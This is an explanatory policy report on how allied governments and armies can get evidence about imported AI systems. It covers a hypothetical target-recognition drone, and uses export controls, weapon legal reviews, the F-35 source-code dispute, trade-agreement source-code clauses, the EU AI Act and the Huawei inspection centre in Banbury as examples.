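In their comments, some companies also complained that the process for becoming an Authorized User was slow and inconsistent, and others wanted the three governments to use the same list of exclusions. State answered that the lists could not match exactly because each country has its own control laws. Another commenter argued that AUKUS could not succeed without similar changes to Foreign Military Sales, which the exemption does not cover. This limit is serious because, according to a State Department official's 2023 statement to Congress, the "vast majority" of US–Australian defence trade went through such sales.

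### A British army and a Polish army

Suppose the British army buys the drone from Example B through a commercial sale. The drone is unclassified and short-range, and neither it nor the model appears on the Excluded Technology List. The army wants labelled test images, a readable copy of the weights, a day of tuning with an engineer, and an explanation of the lock.

The supplier can provide the images and the day of tuning in Britain without a licence. The weights also appear not to need one, whether they count as software or as other technical data. This is a lot of access for a foreign customer, and trade secrecy may now be a bigger obstacle than export law. But if the Defense Department required the lock, the supplier will probably ask the State Department for approval before explaining how it works or how to bypass it.

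The army also has to consider the nationalities of its test team. Separate exemptions can cover employees with a second nationality, but for classified material, a British dual national needs a security clearance equivalent to US SECRET. If the army wants to give the supplier's records to another ally, it needs the State Department's authorisation, because the records remain under US control after they reach Britain.

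Suppose the Polish army buys the same drone. Poland is in NATO, but the AUKUS exemption does not cover it. The supplier would normally need a licence for the images and the weights, and a technical assistance agreement for the engineer's day of tuning. The deadlines for faster processing do not apply either. For a large programme, the supplier could seek one of the broader ITAR authorisations for projects with NATO members, Australia, Japan and Sweden. Canada has its own exemption for certain unclassified items, and the State Department refused to add Canada to the AUKUS scheme because Congress had not included it.

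The British and Polish armies would find it hard to divide the testing between them. If Britain examined the weights and found a weakness, it might need US permission to show Poland the evidence, since a useful report would probably contain the supplier's technical data. Poland would need its own approvals to repeat the work.

The US may ease these rules. In 2025 the State Department rejected an industry proposal for an open general licence that would have let the AUKUS countries pass unclassified defence articles to NATO members and other close partners. On 3 December 2026, however, a senior State Department official said the department hoped to move ahead soon with an ITAR "general license" to pre-approve certain transfers to trusted allies (Brunnstrom, 2026, *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners*, Reuters). For the Polish army, much will depend on whether the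 licence covers technical data and services. If it covers only finished equipment, the army would get the drone sooner but no more evidence of how its model behaves.

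## Weapon reviews and the F-35: what a military buyer must check

The army in Example B has both legal and practical reasons to want evidence about its drone. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". If US arms rules delay the supplier's test records, an ally may lack the evidence it needs for this required review.

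The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006) that a buyer must carry out its own legal review before it signs the contract, and cannot simply adopt the opinion of the seller or another government. The buyer should also get all the relevant data from the seller before the purchase. Britain's defence ministry says in *UK weapon reviews* (2016) that it reviews foreign equipment even if another country's forces already use it and have reviewed it.

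### Which states review weapons

More than 170 countries have joined the Protocol, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. SIPRI (2017) described the procedures of nine of them, including Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States.

The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, has not joined the Protocol. Israel and Turkey, which both sell drones abroad, have not joined either. The US and Israel review weapons as a matter of policy, and Buchan knows of no other state outside the Protocol that does so.

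Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that the duty also follows from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states must "respect and ensure respect" for the law of war. The duty would then apply to states outside the Protocol, equipment that is not clearly a weapon, and systems that change after the army starts using them. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires a review before use, but thinks this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36.

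The army could ask for the US government's own review of the drone. In 2006 the ICRC noted that most US reviews were unclassified and open to freedom-of-information requests, although governments often keep such reviews secret. A US review would be useful, but it applies the law that binds the US. For example, Britain, unlike the US, has joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, so lawyers in the two countries could disagree about the same munition.

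### The evidence a review of the drone needs

The ICRC advises reviewers to start with a full technical description and the intended targets. They then need to know how accurate and reliable the targeting is, how large an area the weapon affects, and whether its user can limit the effects to the target. For the drone, most of this depends on how the target-recognition model behaves.

**Error rates by target type and terrain.** The law of war forbids attacks that do not distinguish between military targets and civilians, so the reviewer has to know which mistakes the model makes as well as how many. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian trucks for tanks. On a road at the front with 10 tanks and 10 trucks, it will flag on average 9.5 tanks and 0.1 trucks, so about 1 per cent of its targets are civilian. On a road further back with 10 tanks and 2,000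 trucks, the same model will flag on average 9.5 tanks and 20 trucks, so about two-thirds of its targets are civilian.

The army might therefore be able to use the drone lawfully on the first road but not on the second, unless someone checks each target. To work this out, the reviewer needs separate error rates for tanks, trucks, buses and ambulances, in each kind of terrain where the army expects to fight. The army has to supply its own estimate of the civilian traffic.

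**Training-data coverage.** The reviewer should ask how many training images show each type of vehicle, in which seasons and landscapes, and how many are synthetic. Buchan warns that systems trained on limited, synthetic or biased data may act unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. If the supplier photographed civilian vehicles only in American towns, for example, the army should test the model on local buses and farm machinery before using it.

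**Behaviour under jamming.** The reviewer must know what the drone does when an enemy cuts its radio link. It might return, land, continue towards a target an operator has already approved, or look for a new one. These are very different legal cases. Even an approved target may have moved next to a school since the operator last saw it, so the reviewer also needs to know how long and how far the drone can travel without contact. Trials should include jammed satellite navigation, because a drone that cannot determine its position may leave its assigned search area.

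The supplier should report how each update changed the error rate for every type of target, including types the update was not meant to affect. Training a model to recognise a new armoured vehicle might make it more likely to mistake a fire engine for one.

According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), the company that designed a weapon may hold extensive performance data that a reviewer could use, but contracts and proprietary claims can prevent it from sharing them. Goussac and Liivoja also list classification, fear of liability and reviewers' lack of technical expertise as obstacles. The state remains responsible for the review even if it cannot get what it needs to carry it out properly.

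### When the seller sends only a summary

Suppose the supplier sends a two-page summary stating that the model classified 96 per cent of test images correctly. The reviewer can at least calculate how bad the unreported results could be. If buses and ambulances made up 5 per cent of the images and all the errors were in that group, the model would have misclassified 80 per cent of the group (0.04 ÷ 0.05), and the summary would still be accurate. This gives the army a specific reason to ask for a breakdown, which the supplier can provide without revealing the weights.

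If the supplier refuses to share details, the army can use its own recordings, including those of local civilian traffic, to test the drone and get much of the missing information. The ICRC recommends that reviewers have the power to demand more information and order experiments.

The reviewer can also approve the drone with restrictions. Buchan suggests limiting a poorly understood system to defensive use, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to operation under direct human control. His example is an unmanned vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it. The army might let the drone attack only tanks, and only in daylight and in areas that civilians have left.

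Such restrictions make weak evidence more acceptable, but they can also remove the reason for buying the weapon. If an operator has to confirm every target, the army cannot use the drone to attack when the enemy jams the link. Detailed evidence is therefore worth paying for, because it may allow uses that the reviewer would otherwise have to forbid.

Some gaps in information may be too serious to address by restricting how a weapon is used. If an army cannot find out what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator, the reviewer may have no basis for saying that anyone can use it lawfully in a jammed area. The ICRC finds it hard to justify buying a weapon without a favourable review. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that the contract require the documents needed for a legal review, as well as repeated assessments as the system changes.

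### When an update needs a new review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and states disagree about when a changed weapon becomes new. The British defence ministry requires a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan considers continuous review unnecessary and would require a new review only after a material change. He thinks software that defends a state's own network needs a new review if someone modifies it to attack an enemy's network, but a drone does not need one just because it is now lighter and uses less fuel.

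Buchan's test works well when engineers know what a change will do. With a trained model, they may not know until they have tested it. Compressing the target-recognition model to save battery power, for example, might make it mistake more buses for troop carriers, even if its behaviour was meant to stay the same. The army could keep a private set of labelled images, test the model on it after every update, and send the drone back for legal review if the error rate for any civilian category rises above an agreed limit. It should also keep the old version in case it needs to revert.

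A model that keeps learning in the field is harder to review because the army has no fixed version to approve. Unless the army has a strong reason to allow such learning, it should ask the supplier to turn it off and deliver changes as numbered updates.

A drone may also need a new review even if it has not changed. The ICRC recommends one when new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance, which could include a series of unexplained misses. Buchan argues that a state must also repeat the review when its legal obligations change, and those on autonomous weapons could change while the drone is in service. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that expert talks ended in September with a weakened report, but that a record number of states favoured negotiating binding rules. The supplier's duty to provide evidence should therefore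 last as long as the army uses the drone.

### Britain and the F-35's source code

Military buyers had this argument about software long before they bought AI models. The best-documented case is the F-35, a stealth fighter made by the US company Lockheed Martin. The Congressional Research Service describes it as the US Defense Department's largest procurement programme and counts 19 governments that have agreed to buy it, including seven partners that shared the development costs.

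Britain was the largest foreign contributor to the F-35 programme, and it wanted enough of the technology, including source code, to maintain and modify its aircraft without asking Washington each time. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, told US senators that Britain could not buy the F-35 without that technology. In May President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the aircraft with "operational sovereignty". The dispute was settled in December, when Drayson signed an agreement on the next stage of the programme.

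The settlement promised Britain certain abilities, but not the source code. In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs for the Pentagon, told Reuters that the US would not give the code to any partner. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* quotes a post by the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, which says Britain had also asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the aircraft, renewed the request in 2006, and received a final refusal in 2009.

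This is a reason for a buyer to list the operations it needs in the contract. A promise of "sovereignty" might let the army in Example B fly its drone wherever it likes without letting it examine the model. The army would do better to ask for the right to load its own test images, read the model's scores, return to an earlier version, and retrain the model for new targets.

### Who prepares and tests the mission data

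The F-35 needs mission data files to recognise threats. These files include models of the radar signals that enemy air defences emit. The aircraft compares the signals it picks up with these models and helps the pilot plan a route that is hard to detect. If the files are wrong or out of date, the pilot may fly too close to a missile battery. The army using the drone has a similar problem because it also depends on foreign specialists to train its system to recognise the enemy.

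According to a US Air Force description quoted by TWZ, a military news site, a US unit programs, tests and distributes F-35 mission data for 11 countries, including Britain, Japan, Poland and Israel. These countries pay the full cost, but US policy bars them from testing the data independently outside the continental United States. Some foreign personnel take part in the work on US soil. The Royal Air Force, for example, has a squadron at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that works on mission data with Australian colleagues. Britain therefore has people who understand the data, but it cannot test the data independently at home.

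Foreign owners depend on the US for repairs too. Manufacturers have sealed many of the electronic units because of export controls, and owners must send them to approved facilities for maintenance. TWZ reports that Lockheed Martin also controls much of the maintenance through its rights to technical data. Owners order parts and load mission data through a US-run computer network, although several countries have added barriers to protect some of their information.

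Israel negotiated better terms than other foreign buyers. According to TWZ, it is the only foreign owner that can operate its F-35s outside the US-run network, install its own software, and carry out the most demanding maintenance independently. It also has a special test aircraft. But Israel still needs spare parts from abroad, and the US Air Force lists it among the countries that receive help with mission data. Permission to add software also doesn't mean Israel can read all the software already on the aircraft.

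The US was willing to relax some of its F-35 restrictions for one close partner, Israel, which shows that the restrictions on other owners are not technically necessary. An army negotiating for the drone could cite Israel's terms, though a small customer with few other suppliers might gain little by doing so.

### The "kill switch"

In early March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence support to Ukraine. Newspapers in several European countries then asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35s it had sold to its allies. Belgium's defence chief, Frederik Vansina, replied on 5 March that he had "no indication that this is possible". Two days later the Swiss defence department said that nobody could remotely block the aircraft and that Switzerland would not need consent to use it for its own defence.

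Lockheed Martin at first referred journalists to these replies. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said, "There is no kill switch." Breaking Defense (2025) described the statement as an attempt to reassure foreign partners. Lockheed Martin also said it gave customers all the infrastructure and data they needed to sustain the aircraft, according to Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025).

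Nobody has produced evidence of a kill switch, but the allied denials alone cannot settle the question because the US has kept the source code from foreign owners. Vansina said only that he had seen no sign of a switch, which is weaker than saying that his engineers had looked for one and ruled it out. The Swiss statement was firmer, but Switzerland had not yet received any of its F-35s. The Pentagon is in a position to know, but the buyers wanted a way to check what it told them.

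The danger of losing support is much better established. If the US stopped supplying parts and mission data, a foreign fleet could keep flying for a while, but with fewer usable aircraft and poorer information about threats. Fortune reported a warning that delayed upgrades could make an entire fleet inoperable. In 2019 the US removed Turkey from the programme, mainly because Turkey had bought Russian air-defence missiles, and blocked delivery of aircraft that Turkey had paid for. The US acted openly and before the aircraft reached Turkey, so this is evidence of political control over deliveries and support but not of a hidden switch.

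The Pentagon's programme office said it remained committed to supporting all users, but some allies were not reassured. *There Is No Kill Switch*, a news article on Lockheed Martin's website, reports that Portugal's defence minister had publicly questioned whether the US might limit use, maintenance or components, and that Canada was considering alternatives to some of its planned purchases.

The argument returned in February 2026, when Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested on a podcast that an F-35 could be "jailbroken" like an iPhone. He did not explain how, and nobody has demonstrated it publicly. Even if it worked, Dutch engineers would have to maintain the altered software without the manufacturer's help. They would also need new mission data and, if they changed how the aircraft finds or attacks targets, probably a new legal review.

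Washington has reasons to hesitate before cutting off an ally. TWZ points out that deliberately grounding a country's aircraft through the network would break the contract and could endanger the rest of the programme. British industry is also closely involved with American defence. BAE Systems, the largest British arms company, earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the US in 2023, compared with 26 per cent in Britain. Justin Bronk of RUSI adds that a country that also relies on the US for targeting, satellite communications and munitions has bigger problems than mission data. These points make a cut-off less likely, or less important on its own, but they do not give an ally any more control if one happens.

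The army should ask whether anyone can disable the drone remotely and what would stop working if the supplier disappeared. The second question is easier to answer. The army can disconnect a few drones from the supplier's network for several months, block all updates, and see which functions fail. It can also hire another company to try retraining the model for a new vehicle, if the contract and US export rules allow it.

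### The Swiss army's assessment of Palantir

Swiss army staff examined similar questions when they assessed military software from Palantir, a US company whose products combine and analyse large amounts of data. In December 2025 the Swiss online magazine Republik reported on their internal assessment, written a year earlier. The staff concluded that technical measures could not rule out access by US authorities to data in the system. They also warned that the army might come to depend on Palantir's specialists, and recommended considering alternatives. Palantir disputed Republik's account and maintains that its customers control their own data.

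The assessment identified a risk but did not show that Palantir had passed anyone's data to the US government. The army could reduce that risk by running the software on a closed network, but it would still have to install updates and might have to let the company's engineers in to fix problems. Army staff therefore had reason to treat data access and dependence on outside specialists as connected.

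The same defence department was buying F-35s at the time. In its reply to the kill-switch reports, it admitted that to be fully independent, Switzerland would have to develop its weapons and their components itself, which it considered unrealistic. Switzerland accepted dependence for a stealth fighter, which has few substitutes, while its army's staff advised looking for alternatives to a data platform. Other governments have weighed the risks differently. Britain entered a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 that could involve up to £750 million of investment in military AI.

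Software of this kind may also need a weapon review, even though it doesn't fire weapons itself. Buchan argues that a system counts as a "means of warfare" under Article 36 if it directly affects an armed force's ability to attack. He includes Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected members of armed groups, although human analysts check its suggestions before an attack. A system that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not count.

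A buyer of US software cannot assume that American lawyers have already reviewed it, because the US reviews weapons and weapon systems but not other means of warfare as a separate category. If an allied army uses an imported data platform to choose targets, its own lawyers may be the first to ask how often the software identifies the wrong person.

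## Trade secrets, source-code clauses and inspection centres

Even when no export licence is needed, trade-secret law lets a seller refuse to let a buyer look inside an AI system. A government can pass a law that compels disclosure, but several trade agreements now limit that power. Some suppliers and governments have agreed to inspection centres as a compromise, where the supplier shows its code under security controls.

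### What the law protects

Article 39 of the *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS) requires members of the World Trade Organization to protect trade secrets. Information qualifies if it is not generally known or easily available to people who normally deal with that kind of information, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder can then stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing it in ways "contrary to honest commercial practices", such as breaking a contract or a confidence.

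Trade secret protection is weaker than a patent. A competitor who works out the same training method independently may use it. In the US and the EU, someone who discovers a secret by studying a product they lawfully possess may also use it, unless a contract forbids it. The army in Example B could therefore take its drone apart without infringing the supplier's trade secrets, but the supplier's standard contract may well ban reverse engineering. The army should remove that ban before it signs, or at least add an exception for safety and security tests.

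AI developers keep secret most of what a buyer would like to see. They guard the weights most closely, partly because copyright may not protect numbers that no person wrote. They also withhold the data mixture (the proportions of code, books, web pages and other material in the training set), the training methods, and the design of filters and other safeguards. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

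Developers have a strong case for keeping weights and data mixtures secret. A patent still protects an invention after it is published, but a lawsuit cannot make leaked weights secret again. A competitor who learned the data mixture could skip many failed experiments. Developers also argue that attackers could use the design of a safeguard filter to get past it. This is partly true, but attackers can also get past a filter by trial and error, and security engineers generally prefer defences that still work when an opponent knows the design. These risks justify limiting who sees the material and what they can take away, but not refusing access to every government.

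A developer can show a trade secret to a government without losing legal protection if the information stays secret and the developer took reasonable steps to keep it so. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register pesticides. The court held that a company loses its property right in a secret by disclosing it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. It also held that the government could owe Monsanto compensation if it broke a legal promise of confidentiality that was in force when the company submitted its data.

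The ministry in Example A should therefore promise confidentiality in writing and limit the number of readers. It should also check its freedom-of-information law. Britain's law exempts trade secrets, but officials must weigh that exemption against the public interest in disclosure.

A government might also legally require a company to disclose a trade secret. In a presentation on access to medicines, 't Hoen (2025) argues that TRIPS allows authorities to compel access to a manufacturer's know-how, because Article 39 forbids only dishonest commercial practices. The argument seems stronger for a safety authority that reads training records and has no plans to build a rival model. But 't Hoen reports that it became contentious in the negotiations on a pandemic agreement.

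### Trade agreements and source code

Newer trade agreements limit governments more directly, with clauses that forbid them from demanding source code as a condition of market access. Negotiators added these clauses because software companies feared that China and other countries would make such demands.

One of the narrower source-code clauses is in the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries that Britain joined in 2024. Article 14.17, reproduced in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, bars members from requiring access to source code as a condition of importing, selling or using software. It covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The United States withdrew from the original agreement in 2017, so the clause does not protect code owned by an American company.

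The United States, Mexico and Canada accepted a broader ban in the USMCA. Article 19.16, in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, covers more than mass-market software and also protects algorithms expressed in source code. Regulators and courts can still require disclosure of code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. Under a footnote, such disclosure does not harm the code's trade-secret status.

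The US consumer group Public Citizen (2025) objects that a regulator may need to see the code before it can show grounds for an investigation, and that the clause limits independent audits. How serious these problems are depends on how "specific" is interpreted. A regulator could argue that a scheduled examination of one company's model is specific enough, but a law requiring every foreign developer to submit its code before selling anything would clearly break the clause.

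In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the US Trade Representative to remove the clause and accused large AI companies of lobbying to strengthen it, according to Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026). In October 2023 the US government withdrew its support for similar rules in World Trade Organization talks, but two years later it was putting them into new agreements.

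Article 207 of the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement bars each side from requiring access to source code but allows voluntary access on commercial terms, including in public procurement. A British ministry buying a French model could therefore negotiate an inspection right in the contract.

### The US deals of 2025 and 2026

The US has concluded ten "agreements on reciprocal trade", and all of them ban the other country from demanding any "particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business. The clauses do not bind the US. CCIA, a trade association that represents Google and Meta, reproduces them in *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026).

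For a government buyer, the procurement exception matters most. CCIA writes that most of the agreements include this exception, but it appears in only five of the ten clauses CCIA reproduces (those for Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador, Indonesia and Malaysia). The treaty texts in the World Trade Institute's *Malaysia*, *Cambodia* and *Indonesia* (2026) show that the exceptions vary widely.

| Agreement | What a government may not demand | Exception for regulators and courts | Government purchases | Security and infrastructure |
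|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Source code of mass-market software | None for investigations, apart from patent matters | Outside the chapter | Critical-infrastructure software is outside the ban |
| USMCA | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | A specific investigation, inspection or case | Outside the chapter | Treaty-wide security exception |
| EU–UK | Source code | Courts, competition authorities and regulators of online safety | Voluntary access allowed | Security exceptions, including for certification |
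| US–Malaysia | Technology, source code and other proprietary knowledge | A specific investigation, inspection or case | Exempt | Exceptions for critical infrastructure and financial stability |
| US–Indonesia | Same as Malaysia | Same as Malaysia | Exempt | None in the clause |
| US–Cambodia | Same as Malaysia | Same as Malaysia | No exemption | None in the clause |

If a Cambodian ministry rejected every bid that did not include access to the weights, the US could call this a condition for doing business in Cambodia. The ministry could answer that the company remained free to sell to everyone else in the country. The ministry seems to have the better argument, but having it might not help much, because the agreement lets either side decide for itself that the other has broken the terms and act under its own law. The US could then impose new tariffs.

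In its agreement, Malaysia also promised to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", so it could have to help enforce the rules that keep evidence from buyers. Most of the partners also agreed to admit US goods that meet US or international standards without requiring further certification, which CCIA considers particularly relevant to products that contain AI. Customers could still test what they buy, but regulators would have less power to require local tests of, for example, an American medical scanner.

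It is unclear how binding these promises are. Each of the ten agreements enters into force only after both sides have completed their domestic procedures and notified each other. After the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the deals in February 2026, Malaysia's trade minister declared its agreement "null and void". Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* reports that the minister then appeared to retreat, and RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) noted in March that neither government had given formal notice of termination. If a seller says that a trade agreement prevents a ministry from asking for code, the ministry should check whether the agreement is in force and whether it exempts procurement.

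### Are weights source code?

Under the CPTPP, the USMCA and the EU–UK agreement, weights are probably not source code, because no programmer writes them. The USMCA also protects algorithms, but only those "expressed in that source code". It defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". A developer could argue that the weights and the program together define such a sequence, but the weights are normally in a separate file that the program loads, not in the source code.

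The industry's wording supports this reading. In an October 2025 comment to the US Trade Representative, CCIA listed "source code, algorithms, model weights and training data" as four separate things that governments should not force companies to disclose. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* from ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals, mentions a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible result of the agreement's review, and such a letter could settle the question.

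The newer US deals almost certainly cover weights and data mixtures as "proprietary knowledge", but their exception for regulators mentions only source code and algorithms. A regulator investigating an accident could clearly demand the program that runs a model, but a developer might argue that the exception does not cover the weights. The regulator's best answer is that a demand during an investigation is not a condition for doing business, so it needs no exception.

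### The EU's power to examine models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission broad powers to examine general-purpose models sold in the EU, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce them with fines. Developers have to keep technical documentation that covers a model's design, training process and data sources. For models that pose "systemic risk", the documentation also has to describe the developer's evaluations and their results.

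The Commission starts by requesting documents. If they are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Act does not list weights here, but "other technical means" could include a supervised session with the weights at the developer's office.

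Officials and experts must protect trade secrets, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and delete it when they no longer need it. These duties address some of the developer's concerns, but they also mean that the Commission cannot simply pass on what it learns to the ministry in Example A, even if the ministry is in an EU country. If the ministry builds its own system on the model, it may have a separate right to information about the model's abilities and limits, because the Act requires developers to give such information to companies and public bodies that build on their models.

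The Act does not help the army in Example B because it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A general-purpose model is not exempt merely because an army also uses it.

US law could forbid a disclosure that EU law requires. The EAR treat Commission officials as foreign persons, but a developer could probably show them most of a general-purpose model's documentation without a licence. The conflict would be much more serious if Commerce sent another is-informed letter about a model the Commission was evaluating.

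The AI Act has no exception for a developer whose own government forbids disclosure, and a US court would be unlikely to accept an EU demand as an excuse for exporting without a licence. The developer could apply for a licence, but Commerce would probably refuse it if it relied on the same military-intelligence rule as in June. The Commission could then fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or restrict the model's sale in the EU. It might hesitate to punish a company for obeying its own government, and neither penalty would produce the evidence, because the EU cannot make the US allow the examination.

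### The Huawei centre in Britain

The best-documented inspection centre is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei, a Chinese company that supplied equipment for Britain's telephone and internet networks, set it up with the British government in November 2010 in response to Britain's concern about the company. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff.

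Staff at the centre needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2019). New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which usually took about six months. In 2018 the centre moved to a new building, which both Britain and Huawei had to approve. British security teams judged it secure enough for sensitive work, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code.

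Because a supplier that pays its own inspectors may be able to influence them, the government added an oversight board in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's technical authority on cyber security, chaired the board at the time of the 2019 report, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, and its fifth audit found only one low-priority problem. The centre also repeatedly criticised its owner's products, which suggests that it was independent.

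In 2018 the board said it could no longer give more than limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. That year the centre had 38 staff and completed 39 product evaluations, up from 27 in 2017. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and weak cryptography, and some flaws reported in earlier versions remained in newer ones. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference.

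Huawei announced plans to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering. The board welcomed the plan but noted that Huawei had not specified what the money would pay for. In its 2019 report, the board saw no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before and again gave only limited assurance. It could give even that only because the centre's work had given Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects.

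The centre also struggled to prove that the code it inspected was the code in use. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file that runs on the equipment. The centre tried to compile Huawei's source code and show that the result was equivalent to the binary Huawei had released. Without this check, Huawei could have shown the inspectors clean code and installed something else, deliberately or by mistake.

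By 2018 the centre and Huawei had achieved a repeatable build for only one product, and no British operator could use that version. Huawei supplied three more products for testing, but the centre had not finished checking them by year's end. Huawei's disorderly build process was the main obstacle. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same source. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings. Eight years after the centre opened, the board still could not be confident that the inspected source code matched the software in British networks.

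Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors, but the report does not support this. The NCSC had given its opinion on the cause of the defects it knew about, but it could not rule out hidden functions in binaries that nobody had traced to their source code.

The board still gave only limited assurance in the next year's report, although the centre's skills had improved and the auditors again had no major concerns, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) recorded progress on matching source code to binaries during 2020, but no overall improvement towards the quality the NCSC expected.

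By then Britain had decided to remove Huawei from its 5G mobile networks, largely because of US export controls. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign manufacturers from using US technology to make chips for Huawei. Britain had spent a decade learning to inspect Huawei's products, but the NCSC expected the restriction to make the company switch to unfamiliar components, and concluded that it could no longer be sure of managing the risk. In July the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told operators to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027.

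### Russian reviews and the American response

US companies have also undergone such inspections. Western suppliers needed security certificates to sell software to parts of the Russian government, and Russian reviewers asked to see their source code. Reuters reported in 2017 that Cisco, IBM and SAP were among the companies that had agreed. The reviewers usually worked in "clean rooms", where they could read the code but not copy it. Symantec, an American security company, had stopped allowing these reviews because it doubted that a testing laboratory was independent of the Russian state.

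A review of ArcSight, software that the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its networks, caused particular concern in Washington. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had let Echelon, a Russian testing company, examine the source code. HPE said it had supervised the work outside Russia and that no code had left the site. Echelon's president told Reuters that Echelon had to report any vulnerabilities to the Russian government, but did so only after alerting the developer. There was no public evidence that Russia had used the review for an attack, but a clean room gives limited protection because a reviewer can remember a flaw without copying the code.

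Congress responded with section 1655 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019, which requires suppliers of certain Pentagon systems, including weapons, to disclose whether they have let governments that Washington regards as cyber threats review the source code of products the Pentagon uses. For products developed specifically for the Pentagon, suppliers must disclose code reviews by any foreign government, including allies. The Pentagon can then require measures to reduce the risk.

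The law does not forbid such reviews, but it gives suppliers another reason to refuse. If the drone in Example B had been developed for the Pentagon, the supplier would have to report any British army review of its code. It is unclear whether showing the army the weights would count as a review of "code", and the trade agreements are unclear on the same point.

Other companies have opened inspection centres to win customers' trust. Microsoft lets governments read its source code at secure sites in several parts of the world. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened a centre in Zurich in 2018 where visitors could also compile its software and compare the result with the version on sale, a check that had caused the inspectors in Banbury trouble. The US still banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024. Officials feared that the Russian government could use its power over the company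 to obtain data or interfere with updates, and inspecting existing code could not rule that out.

### Inspecting a model instead of a program

It should be easier to match an inspected model to the model in use, at least for the army. Nobody has to compile weights, so the army can compare hashes if it can read the file on the drone. If the supplier compresses the weights to fit the drone's chip, the hash will change, so the inspectors should do the compression themselves or test the compressed version.

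It is much harder to prove that a particular data set produced the weights. An inspector would have to repeat the training, which would be far too expensive for a leading general-purpose model. Even with identical data and code, the new weights might not match, because large clusters can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. The developer could instead save copies of the model during training and let inspectors rerun a few short stretches between them. This would provide good evidence about those stretches but leave most of the training unchecked. The drone's model may be small enough for the army to pay for a full repeat.

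The bigger difference is that inspectors can read a program but not a neural network. In Banbury, a few dozen specialists could find a default password in the code and tell Huawei which lines to change. Inspectors cannot find or fix a flaw in a model's weights by reading them, so a centre for AI models would need powerful computers and people who can design experiments. It could still inspect the code of the software around the model, including the filters, the drone's camera software and the program that installs updates.

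Checking engineering records, as the Huawei board did, would be just as useful for AI. Inspectors could ask a developer to show which data and training run produced a given version, who approved it, and what changed since the last one. If the developer could not answer, the buyer would learn something important about its quality control without needing access to the model's weights.

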